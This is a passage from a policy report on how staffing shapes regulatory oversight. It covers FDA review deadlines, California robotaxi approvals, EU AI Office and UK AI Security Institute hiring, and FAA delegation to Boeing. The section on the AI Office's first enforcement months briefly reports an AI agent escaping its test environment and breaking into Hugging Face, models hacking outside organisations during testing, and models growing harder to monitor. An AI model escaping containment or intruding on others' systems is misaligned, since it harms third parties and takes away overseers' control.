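Managers can also meet the goal date by refusing the drug. A refusal sends the work back to the company and carries much less risk to the agency's reputation, but patients may wait longer for a good drug. A staff shortage could therefore lead to more refusals, which would not appear in studies of approved drugs.

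### Late decisions and silent approvals

The consequences of missing a deadline depend on the kind of deadline. When the FDA misses a goal date, the drug stays off the market. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* notes that no law requires the FDA to meet the date. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*, Congress can write binding deadlines for other agencies into law and add penalties for missing them, and people harmed by a delay can sometimes sue to make an agency act. Even if a court orders the agency to decide, the order does not approve anything.

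Under a default rule, an application is approved unless the agency objects by the deadline. The invented agency from the start of this reference could fully review only 12 of its 30 applications a year and left 18 companies waiting. Under this rule, all 18 products could go on sale without a review. The staff shortage would then endanger the public instead of hurting applicants, and companies would lose a reason to support a bigger budget for the agency.

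### Drugs approved just before the goal date

The best-known study of deadlines and drug safety is *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, which Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008. They compared new drugs that the FDA approved shortly before its review deadline with drugs it approved at other times, checking which were later withdrawn for safety reasons, received a new black-box warning (the most serious kind on an American drug label) or lost a dosage form. Of the drugs approved near the deadline, 14% were withdrawn or received a new black-box warning, compared with 3% of the rest.

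The FDA could not reproduce these numbers, and three of its staff, Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple, disputed the data in a letter to the journal. Carpenter admitted leaving out "four or five" black-box warnings but replied that the FDA's records had missed many too, and he released his data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, after correction, 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline had severe problems, compared with 5% of 226 others.

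The corrections reduced the ratio from nearly five to three, which is still large. Because the percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, reclassifying a few drugs could change the result substantially. If four of those 13 drugs belonged in the other group, the gap would shrink to about 11% versus 6.5%.

The two sides may also have disagreed about which approvals were near a deadline. An FDA official said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the goal date, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. In Carpenter's corrected data, only 28% of drugs were approved in that period. One likely reason is that a company can resubmit a drug after a refusal, which gives the FDA a new goal date. If researchers count only from the first submission, an approval just before the second date appears to have been made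 without deadline pressure.

Carpenter and colleagues (2012) analyzed a longer period, covering 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of the review, they estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug it had not yet approved, holding constant the number of staff in its drug center. The table gives the results for standard drugs as multiples of the model's baseline approval rate.

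| Month of review | Submitted before 1993, no deadline | 12-month deadline (1993–97) | 10-month deadline (from 1997) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 7.77 |
| 11 | 0.33 | 1.06 | 3.51 |
| 12 | 0.12 | 11.70 | 3.80 |
| 13 | 0.08 | 2.95 | 6.36 |
| 14 | 0.33 | 1.50 | 1.79 |

When the deadline moved from 12 months to 10, the peak in approvals moved with it. This is strong evidence that deadlines change when the FDA acts. Priority drugs, which have a six-month deadline, show a similar peak, with approval about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth. However, standard drugs under the 10-month deadline had nearly as high an approval rate in month 13 as at the peak.

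To study safety, Carpenter and colleagues used 337 drugs from the years after 1992. They compared approvals in the last two months before the deadline with all others, allowing for the disease, the year, priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience. For drugs approved near the deadline:

- The odds of a new black-box warning were 3.3 times as high.
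- The odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high.
- The FDA and manufacturers issued about 1.7 times as many safety alerts.
- The odds that a dosage form would leave the market were 1.5 times as high, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The figure for withdrawals is the most alarming and the least certain. The published standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 32, compared with 1.2 to 8.7 for black-box warnings, so the data are compatible with either a modest or a very large increase in the risk of withdrawal.

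FDA staff disputed this analysis too. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli wrote that the analysis contained several clear errors and left out obvious differences between the drugs. After they corrected the data and added other variables, the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors* (2017), a separate study of 219 drugs, Schick, Miller and colleagues also found no link between the timing of approval and later safety problems.

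The FDA has an interest in this result, but it also has the best records. A bigger weakness, which also limited Berndt and colleagues' study, is that safety withdrawals are rare. There were only 11 among the 219 drugs. If 28% of the drugs had been near-deadline approvals, doubling their risk would have raised the expected number of withdrawals among them only from about three to about five.

### Haste or harder cases?

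Drugs approved near the deadline could be more dangerous even if nobody rushed. Reviewers may approve straightforward drugs early and argue over the difficult ones until the last week. Schick, Miller and colleagues found that drugs with a black-box warning at approval were 3.9 times as likely to get another one later, often for an unrelated danger. Such drugs may also take longer to review, because the agency and the company have to agree on the warning. Carpenter and colleagues' main models do not include whether a drug had a black-box warning at approval, so this could explain some of their result.

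The overall safety record also gives only limited support to the idea that haste made reviews worse. If deadlines had worsened many reviews, drug withdrawals should have become more common after 1992, but Berndt and colleagues found no clear increase. A higher risk near the deadline with little change overall would be expected if deadlines mostly changed which drugs the FDA approved in which month.

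In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff worried that deadlines left too little time to consult outside advisers and led to rushed labels. Carpenter and colleagues found that the FDA convened its advisory committees for a smaller share of drugs after the deadlines began. The evidence that drugs approved just before the deadline had fewer such meetings was weaker, because only one of two models gave a statistically significant result.

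Better evidence comes from dates unrelated to the FDA's goals. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied drug approvals in the United States, Europe and Asia. Nearly 19% came in December, more than double the average for other months. American approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and approvals in China, Japan and South Korea rose before Lunar New Year. A holiday does not make a drug harder to assess, so the regulators were probably trying to finish pending work before the holidays.

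Drugs approved in these busy periods had more reported side effects, including deaths. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that December drugs were more novel or had taken longer to review, or that American companies had timed their applications to get a December decision. The December rush was larger in years when regulators had approved few drugs in earlier months, and drugs approved in those larger rushes had even more reported side effects. The number of reports also depends on how many people take a drug, which the main comparison does not measure directly. But the holiday pattern makes it much harder to attribute all the additional reports to difficult cases.

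Deadlines clearly change the timing of approvals, and haste probably makes some of those approvals less safe. The size of that effect is very uncertain, and the sevenfold figure for withdrawals is not a sound basis for designing a drug agency. Abolishing formal deadlines would not remove the problem, because regulators rush before holidays even without a formal deadline. Cohen and colleagues suggest spreading approvals more evenly over the year, or giving some drugs approved in busy periods a second review before final approval. They also note that faster approval could help patients overall if regulators are normally too cautious, though that would be a reason to relax the standard all year, not only in December.

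### How California approves robotaxi services

To charge passengers for driverless rides, a company with a DMV permit applies to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) by advice letter, a type of request that electricity companies and other utilities also use. Anyone can protest the request within 20 days. Under the commission's general rules, some routine advice letters are approved by default after an initial review period, normally 30 days, unless staff suspend them.

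The five commissioners vote on a company's first application for driverless service. Once approved, the company can request an expansion through a Tier 2 advice letter, a simpler filing that staff can decide without a vote. The table lists the six robotaxi filings since 2021. Its sources are CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status* and, for the 2026 approval, CPUC's *Advice Letter Status Certificate* (2026).

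| Request | Filed | Approved | Days | Decided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, first approval | 5 November 2021 | 2 June 2022 | 209 | Commissioners |
| Waymo, first approval | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 | Commissioners |
| Cruise, expansion | 16 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 237 | Commissioners |
| Waymo, expansion | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 | Staff |
| Waymo, expansion | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 | Staff |
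| Waymo, expansion | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 | Staff |

Every one of these filings ended in a written decision, so no robotaxi service has expanded because the commission's staff ran out of time.

Waymo's 2024 request shows how the procedure works. On 11 January the DMV allowed the company to operate in parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula. Eight days later Waymo asked the CPUC for permission to charge for rides there. By the 8 February deadline, staff had received 81 letters of support and five protests, four from local public bodies and one from a taxi drivers' group. Waymo replied on 13 February.

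On 21 February staff suspended Waymo's request, which gave the commission until 19 June to decide. A spokesperson said the commission needed time to review the responses "carefully" (Blalock, 2024, *Waymo Can Now Expand to Los Angeles and San Francisco Peninsula*). Staff approved the request nine days after suspending it.

Staff had a narrow question to answer in those nine days. Waymo had to submit a passenger safety plan covering how riders identify the right car, what happens if someone threatens them and how they reach a human for help, among other matters. In CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0002* (2024), staff explain that they could only check whether this plan met the commission's existing requirements. The DMV was responsible for judging whether the cars drove safely. Los Angeles wanted more local control and more data, and the taxi drivers argued that the plan ignored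 emergency workers and other road users. Staff ruled that none of the five protests gave valid grounds for objection.

A longer review would not have widened that question. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo is cleared to launch robotaxi service in Los Angeles* (2024) quotes a critic who doubted the regulators' diligence because Waymo had recently issued a recall, after two of its cars hit the same towed pickup truck minutes apart. The commission's staff could have spent all 120 days on the passenger plan without investigating those collisions. The commissioners took 237 days to approve Cruise's expansion, and within days its cars were blocking emergency workers.

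Several protesters asked the commissioners to review the staff decision, but Waymo could operate in the meantime. CPUC's *Draft Resolution TL-19150* found no legal error in the approval. CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* states that the commission can modify, suspend or revoke a permission after granting it.

The simpler procedure for expansions was still in use in 2026, when Waymo made a much larger request. Staff suspended the request until 27 June, 150 days after filing (the initial 30 days plus 120 more), and later extended the suspension to 25 September. In May Waymo sent more information on how it kept unaccompanied children out of its cars and protected riders during service disruptions. Electrek's *Waymo wins California approval to expand robotaxis across 18 counties* (2026) reports that staff approved the expansion, which covers 18 counties, in August. If staff had been unable to suspend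 the request, the review period would have ended in February, nearly three months before Waymo supplied this information.

The power to suspend therefore makes the default much less dangerous. Suspension also does fairly little harm to an established company like Waymo, which can keep running its existing service while it waits. A new company has no service to fall back on, so a long suspension could help the market leader. The commission also still needs staff to do the review. The official who signed the 2024 approval was both interim director of the division and manager of its transportation policy work, which suggests that the commission did not have managers to spare.

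### A fixed number of days for an AI regulator

The EU AI Act already contains a default of this kind for tests, though not for the release of a model. Under Article 60, a company must send a testing plan to a national authority before it tests certain high-risk AI systems that are not yet on sale, such as one that screens job applicants, on real people. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, except in countries whose law does not allow silent approval.

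An understaffed authority could let test plans through without reading them, but the Act limits the harm this could cause. A test may last up to six months and can be extended once for up to another six. Participants must normally consent, and the authority can stop a test that goes wrong.

Some of those limits would disappear if legislators copied the 30-day rule for the release of general-purpose AI models, because a released model can reach millions of people who never agreed to take part in a test. The regulator would also need enough staff for its busiest month, not just an average one. Suppose it has ten testers who each provide 900 hours of review a year, and a proper review takes 700 hours. The testers can supply 9,000 hours a year, more than the 7,000 that ten models need, but only 750 hours a month. If two companies file in the same week, each model gets 375 hours, about half of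 what it needs.

Companies might time their filings to coincide with a rival's or with a holiday. Cohen and colleagues found no such behaviour among American drug companies, but those companies' drugs would not have been approved automatically if the regulator failed to respond.

A power to suspend default approval, like the CPUC's, would help the AI regulator in busy months. The regulator should not have to prove that a model is dangerous before using this power, because the review is meant to find that out. Unlimited suspensions would reduce the deadline to a target, so legislators might allow one extension per review. They might also require the regulator to publish how often it extends reviews, since needing extensions for most models would show that it has too few staff.

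Legislators could also narrow the question reviewers must answer. Thirty days may be plenty to check that a company has filed a complete safety report, just as the CPUC's staff could check a passenger plan in six weeks. But that check would not establish whether the model can help someone attack a power station, and the public may assume it did.

Default approval is easier to defend if the regulator can still undo it. When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the regulator could finish testing after the release and order the developer to restrict the model or switch it off. But if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, anyone can make copies that the regulator cannot retrieve. For those releases, the law should require the regulator's explicit approval, even if short staffing delays the release.

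## Hiring for AI oversight in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has had the power to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models, test the models itself and fine those that break the rules. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. In 2024 the Commission planned to give it about 140 staff, a number it reached only in 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute, which cannot order a company to do anything, had about 250 staff by August 2025. Money explains much of the difference in staffing, but the AI Office has also struggled to fill posts it had already decided to create.

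### What the AI Office can order

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes powers that the office can use one after another. It starts by demanding documents, such as a summary of the training data or the company's report on a model's risks. If the documents are not enough, or if the office's panel of outside scientists warns of a large-scale danger, the office can evaluate the model and require access to it, including its source code. It can then order the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model or take it off the market. A company can avoid such an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

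Fines for breaking the model rules can reach 3% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* explains that the 7% limit given in some press reports applies to prohibited uses of AI. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. A 1% chance of that fine is an expected cost of €90 million, about twice the €46.5 million in funding that Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports for the office. A small office can therefore worry a very large company if its staff can find a violation and defend the finding in court.

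The powers differ greatly in how much staff time they take. One lawyer can draft a demand for documents in a few days and send it to thirty companies. Reading the answers takes much longer, and testing whether a model can help someone attack a computer network requires specialists whom AI companies also want to hire.

### How many people work there

In May 2024 the European Commission planned an AI Office of more than 140 people, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*. Sixty already worked for the Commission and 80 would be new, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Why work at the EU AI Office?* By December the office had about 85 staff. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, wrote in *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024) that only about 30 of them were working on the Act itself. The rest dealt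 with matters such as international coordination and the use of AI for social good.

In autumn 2025 the European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. But in 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the European Parliament that it had "more than 140", including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that most people in that unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Either the office did not fill many of the 35 posts, or other staff left while it was filling them.

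Just before the new powers took effect, the press published staff counts that seem to contradict each other. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counted only the unit that evaluates advanced models. Politis counted 71 people in two units, one for AI safety and one for regulation and compliance. If both counts are right, the compliance unit has about 35 people. The Associated Press reported that the office was expanding by 38 people "who will begin monitoring AI companies" (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). These are almost certainly the same posts as the "approximately 40" that Politis expects to become available during 2027. In August 2026 the Commission had only advertised these posts, so nobody in them was monitoring companies yet.

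| Date | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | More than 140 | Planned size of the whole office | Law Society of Ireland |
| December 2024 | About 85 | Whole office, about 30 of them on the AI Act | Voss |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Whole office | Transformer |
| 2026, before August | More than 140 | Whole office, over 40 of them in the safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
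| July 2026 | 36 | Unit that evaluates advanced models | Stan |
| July 2026 | 71 | Safety and compliance units together | Politis |
| 2027 (planned) | 38 or about 40 | New contract posts in those two units | McNeil; Politis |

The remaining difference, between 36 and "over 40" staff in the safety unit, is small. A few people may have left, or one count may include staff on loan from national governments.

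Most of the growth seems to have been in enforcement. If Voss's 30 and Politis's 71 cover roughly the same work, those teams gained 41 people in 19 months, while the whole office gained about 55. Critics who quote the office's total size overstate its capacity to supervise AI companies, but counting only the 36 leaves out the lawyers and compliance staff needed to pursue a case.

### Why a funded post can stay empty

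AI Office job adverts in 2025 offered salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, and EU staff pay little tax on them. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Transformer that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector. But technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year. The American testing centre, CAISI, faces the same competition for experts.

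A bigger budget does little about this while the pay scale is fixed. An extra $1 million a year would pay eight more people at the top of the AI Office's range, but the office could not use it to offer four people $250,000 each, even if those four were the ones it needed.

Slow recruitment makes matters worse. Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for strict AI rules. The effect on staffing can be large. Suppose an office has 100 posts, 15 people leave each year and each replacement takes eight months to arrive. On average,

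15 × 8/12 = 10 posts

are empty at any time. If half of all searches fail because the chosen candidate has gone elsewhere, and the office has to start again, the average vacancy lasts 16 months and 20 posts are empty. The office has the money for 100 people throughout.

All AI Office staff must be EU citizens, and there is pressure to balance nationalities across the 27 member countries. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thought this balance was an unwritten political wish, not a formal requirement. The citizenship rule excludes most American, Canadian and Indian researchers and, since Brexit, British ones, many of whom live a train ride from Brussels. According to Siddhi Pal of the European think tank Interface, there are very few AI experts with European nationality, and many of them have moved to the United States or to cities such as London and Paris.

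Security clearance can delay hiring further. An evaluator who tests whether a model could help build a weapon may need to see secret material, and a government first has to check that person's background and foreign ties. How much this slows hiring depends on how many posts require clearance. Clearance is probably hardest to get for people who have lived in several countries, as many AI researchers have.

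The delay is clearest in the office's senior posts. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and about 19 months later the Commission announced that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor. The post of safety unit head was still vacant in March 2026, according to GPAI Oversight, a website about the EU's model rules. That was 22 months after the Commission announced the unit. One adviser's salary is a tiny part of a €46.5 million budget, so a lack of money cannot explain why the adviser's post took so long to fill.

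Despite these obstacles, the Commission recruited 27 technology specialists for the office in 2024. Its safety unit has attracted Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the RAND think tank, and Simon Möller from Google. People sometimes accept much lower pay for public work they consider important, but an office that depends on this will have trouble planning its growth.

The Commission has also looked for expertise outside its staff. In June 2026 it appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts for two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). If each member gave the office ten working days a year, the panel would supply 600 days, or about three staff-years. That would help with difficult questions but would not replace a permanent team. The office also invited contractors to bid for €9.08 million of work on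 assessing model risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The EU's cybersecurity agency provides some support as well.

### How many would be enough?

Pour Demain, a think tank that works on AI policy, recommended that the EU have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose AI models by 2030. It concluded, Christoph reports, that the office's projected staff and budget looked inadequate for the enforcement ahead. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts later made the same request in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Voss asked in 2024 for over 200 people in the two enforcement units by the end of 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, have called for 100 staff in the safety unit and 200 in all. Both helped lead the drafting of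 the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act's model rules.

AI Founders compares the requested 160 people with the 36 in the evaluation unit, which implies more than a fourfold increase. The 71 people in both units are probably a fairer starting point, since supervising a company takes lawyers as well as testers, and reaching 160 from there would mean growing by a factor of about 2.3. The office added 41 people to this work between December 2024 and July 2026, or about 26 a year. At that rate it would reach 160 around the beginning of 2030. Meeting the target would therefore require the Commission to keep up its recent pace of hiring for another three and a half years, which is demanding but not unreasonable.

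Review hours give a rough estimate of how 160 staff would affect rigor. If each person supplies 900 hours of review a year, as at the invented agency at the start of this reference, 71 people supply 63,900 hours and 160 supply 144,000. If half of those hours go to the five companies with the most advanced models, each company would get about 6,400 hours now, the work of seven people, and 14,400 hours with 160 staff, the work of 16.

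Seven people could probably read everything one developer submits and ask good questions about it. They would struggle to run their own tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control on each new model, especially if the developer releases several a year. Sixteen might manage some of these tests. The case for 160 is therefore much stronger if the EU wants its own evidence about models than if it only wants to check companies' reports.

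The people asking for a bigger office generally also want stricter enforcement, so their numbers may be too high. But the Commission agrees that 71 people is too few, since it plans to add about 40 posts. If it fills them all and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people by the end of 2027. The new posts include legal officers and paralegals as well as technology specialists, according to the news site Forkast, so only some will add to the office's testing capacity.

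### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies before the regulator, calls the office's earlier approach very cooperative in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office headed each letter "Simple request for information". If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and fine the company for ignoring that too, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

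Questions about copyright went to more than 30 companies that had either not published the required summary of their training data or not answered the office's informal questions. Some developers of the most advanced models also received questions about safety and security: how they prevent people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen said some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Such dialogue can save both sides time, but outsiders cannot check how thorough it was.

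These were sensible first targets for a small team. Anyone can see whether a company has published its training summary, so the office could find violators without testing any models. AI Founders predicted that a staff of 36 would have to enforce the rules selectively and in response to complaints. The office has opened separate complaint channels for the public, whistleblowers and businesses that build on other companies' models. A larger office might have started the same way, though, since regulators normally ask for documents before they investigate.

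In July, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked into three outside organisations during testing. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the AI Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

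In October Virkkunen disclosed that the office had sent requests to both companies. It did so after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Someone at the office had evidently read the documents closely enough to see what was missing. In November the Commission also asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

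By late November the Commission had not announced a compulsory evaluation, a fine or an order to restrict a model. That month Pour Demain and other groups urged EU leaders to go beyond information requests and use the Act's stronger powers. They also pointed out that the Act's most demanding rules depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for example on computing power and test results.

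The lack of fines is weak evidence of a staff shortage so soon after enforcement began. The Commission's team for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, had more staff, long experience of competition cases and funding from a levy on large platforms. It opened a case against X, formerly Twitter, within months of the rules taking effect, but imposed no fines in its first year. If the AI Office has still opened no formal case by the summer of 2027, normal caution will be a much less convincing explanation.

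The law may also be a bigger obstacle than staffing in the two hacking cases. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, and both incidents happened during tests, so legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers them. Similarly, in the Cruise case in California, regulators knew about the problem but lacked a suitable power to address it. Hiring another 40 evaluators would not settle the legal question, although a few more lawyers might help the office argue its side.

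A New York Times investigation, summarised in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, attributed problems with enforcement to staffing and budget constraints and to fears that strict rules would make Europe less competitive. Voss, still a critic in autumn 2026, said enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. The competitiveness fears could matter more than the staff shortage, because a Commission that is unsure whether it wants strict enforcement has less reason to recruit quickly.

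### National authorities

Under the Act, the AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, systems such as chatbots that a company builds on its own model, and AI within very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and the EU's data protection supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions.

Each of the 27 member countries had to name its authorities by August 2025, and many missed the deadline, according to Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule*. The 31 groups that complained were particularly worried about Hungary, which had passed a law allowing the police to use facial recognition at Pride events, a use that legal experts said the AI Act bans. More money for the regulator would not be enough in such a case, because the government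 that has to appoint the regulator is also the likely offender.

National arrangements still lagged behind the EU's own in 2026, according to Shadow AI Watch, a website about AI compliance. FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Begins* reports that Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, was still setting up its national AI office that summer. By November, member countries' representatives had met at the AI Board to compare their experience of supervising the market and enforcing the bans, so at least some authorities had begun work.

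The EU had already given the latecomers more time before the AI Office's new powers began in August. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to August 2028. Until the definition of "high-risk" takes effect, no system legally belongs to that category. According to a Council of the EU document, some duties that are formally in force therefore have no practical effect, including those in Article 86, which gives people the right to an explanation of certain decisions made with AI. The postponement avoids a period in which strict rules apply but nobody checks compliance, though the public waits longer for protection.

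The same reform increased the AI Office's workload by giving it sole responsibility for systems that a company builds on its own model. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* that the office wanted 53 more staff for its wider role and for running a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can try out products under supervision. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in a separate post that the Commission planned to move €12 million from its Digital Europe Programme to pay for the expansion. Putting scarce experts in one office makes sense, because 27 authorities could not each build a team able to test an advanced model. But the 40 posts planned for 2027 may be largely for these added duties. If so, they will deepen the supervision of models less than 40 posts devoted to that work would.

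### How the UK institute hired faster

The UK government set up its AI Security Institute in 2023. It had over 150 staff by December 2024 and about 250 by August 2025, about 90 of whom were technical staff. Its senior recruits include Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, from OpenAI. Leung also became an adviser to Prime Minister Keir Starmer.

Several of the AI Office's difficulties are less severe for the UK institute. It can pay more than typical civil service salaries, and it says in its job adverts that it can work with "nearly all nationalities" for many technical roles. Ian Hogarth, its chair, told Transformer that the government had freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy so that it could operate like a start-up.

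The gap between the two bodies is wider in specialised staff than in total headcount. The institute has 250 people, less than twice the AI Office's 140, but much of the AI Office promotes the use of AI or coordinates policy. The institute has 3.5 times as many people as the AI Office's enforcement units, which have 71. The AI Office's safety unit has between 20 and about 40 people with technical backgrounds, so the UK has at least twice as many.

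Transformer's article suggests that different hiring rules may be one reason for the staffing gap, but budget explains a large part of it. The UK institute started with £100 million ($135 million) and the AI Office with $55 million, a ratio of about 2.5. In autumn 2025, the institute had twice as many staff in total. That is $540,000 per employee for the institute and $440,000 for the AI Office, so the AI Office had slightly more people for its money. The comparison is crude, since the two sums may cover different periods and the AI Office started with 60 people who already worked for the Commission. Still, if hiring rules were the main constraint, one would expect the AI Office to have fewer people for its money.

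The AI Office left some planned posts empty, including the scientific adviser's, and ended up with closer to 140 staff than 160. Slow recruitment, low pay and the citizenship rule are better explanations for these gaps, which budget cannot explain. These obstacles matter most for technical experts, who have the best offers elsewhere. A rigid hiring system can still recruit policy officers and administrators, so an office can reach a respectable headcount and still have too few people to test models.

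The effect of location is hard to separate from that of the hiring rules. London has DeepMind and many other AI employers, so a researcher can join the institute, and later leave it for a company, without moving house. A specialist who joins the AI Office usually has to move to Brussels, which has far fewer AI jobs. If the EU dropped its citizenship rule, an American researcher in London would become eligible but might still not want to move to Brussels.

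The two bodies' missions also differ. Uuk noted that many of the institute's staff may be able to work entirely on advanced AI, outside a regulatory setting. The AI Office has well over 100 responsibilities, and its evaluators have to produce findings that can survive a legal challenge. Some researchers will find that work less attractive than publishing results, while others may prefer an office whose findings a company has to act on. An attractive mission evidently doesn't produce a large staff without money, since CAISI has nearly the same mission as the UK institute but its 2026 budget could pay for at most 43 people.

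Staff have moved in both directions between the AI Office and the UK institute. At least two left the AI Office for the institute in 2025, and Friederike Grosse-Holz left the institute for the AI Office's safety unit. Those who left the AI Office had already been through the EU's recruitment process and met its citizenship rule, so neither can have driven them away. Pay, location or the work itself are more likely reasons. The institute could hire them only because the UK is open to foreigners.

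The EU could therefore copy parts of the UK model without giving up its legal powers. It could pay technical evaluators on a separate, higher scale, admit non-EU citizens to posts that do not involve secret material, and let some staff work from Paris or Amsterdam. The last two changes would cost little.

The UK's flexibility also has drawbacks. The AI Act requires the Commission to supervise the developers of advanced models, but no comparable British law requires the institute's tests, so a future government could shrink the institute as quickly as this one built it. If a developer refuses to share a model, the institute's 90 technical experts cannot test it before release, whereas the AI Office can demand access and fine developers that refuse.

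## Relying on companies and the auditors they pay

Many regulators have the legal right to examine a product but too few staff to do it, so they often delegate, letting the company or an auditor it pays do checks that the agency would otherwise do. The UK's AI Security Institute, by contrast, has skilled testers but needs a developer's consent to see an unreleased model.

Delegation has advantages besides saving public money. A manufacturer's engineers may have worked on a design for years, and an agency can rarely hire anyone who knows it as well. The company can also add checkers when its work grows, without waiting for a legislature to pass a budget. The obvious drawback is that the checkers depend on the company for their pay.

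In some fields companies check themselves. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, for example, and robotaxi companies write their own safety cases. In other fields the company pays an outside auditor, who is less involved with the product but hopes to be hired again the next year. In a third arrangement, which isn't quite delegation, a public body or nonprofit does the checking with its own staff, but the company decides what they may see.

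### Aircraft makers' employees who act for the government

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve each new aircraft design, and every finished aircraft needs a certificate that it matches the design and is safe to fly. The FAA doesn't have the staff to check every drawing and test, so it authorizes some of the manufacturers' own employees to act for it. Under a programme dating from 2005, large manufacturers run units of these employees, called Organization Designation Authorizations (ODAs). The manufacturer pays the unit's members, but they can sign on the FAA's behalf, for example to confirm that a part they have watched being tested meets federal rules.

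The Boeing 737 MAX went through this process. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, flight control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading.

An international panel of aviation authorities then reviewed how the FAA had certified the aircraft. It found that Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA team overseeing them had 45, only 24 of them engineers (Insurance Journal, 2019). That is one FAA engineer for about every 60 people in the unit. If everyone had the same number of hours for reviews, the whole FAA team could have repeated at most 3% of the unit's work, even if it did nothing else. The panel recommended that the FAA review its staffing.

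The FAA also lacked information. Boeing had left details of MCAS out of some of its manuals, so the FAA's pilot experts could not properly judge what training airline pilots would need. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general, who audits the FAA, found that weaknesses in the agency's guidance and procedures had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, as AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports. More engineers would not have supplied the missing details, and they might have noticed the omission only if they had time to study the whole flight control system.

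The inspector general concluded that Boeing's unit was not "adequately independent" and cited cases in which managers pressed its members for a finding of compliance "without sufficient time to perform a review", according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*. A whistleblower report from the Senate Commerce Committee says that an engineer named Kucera had to test engines on the FAA's behalf while also preparing the same engines to pass. The FAA was often understaffed and at times lacked the skills to certify complex systems, according to AirInsight's summary of the committee's findings.

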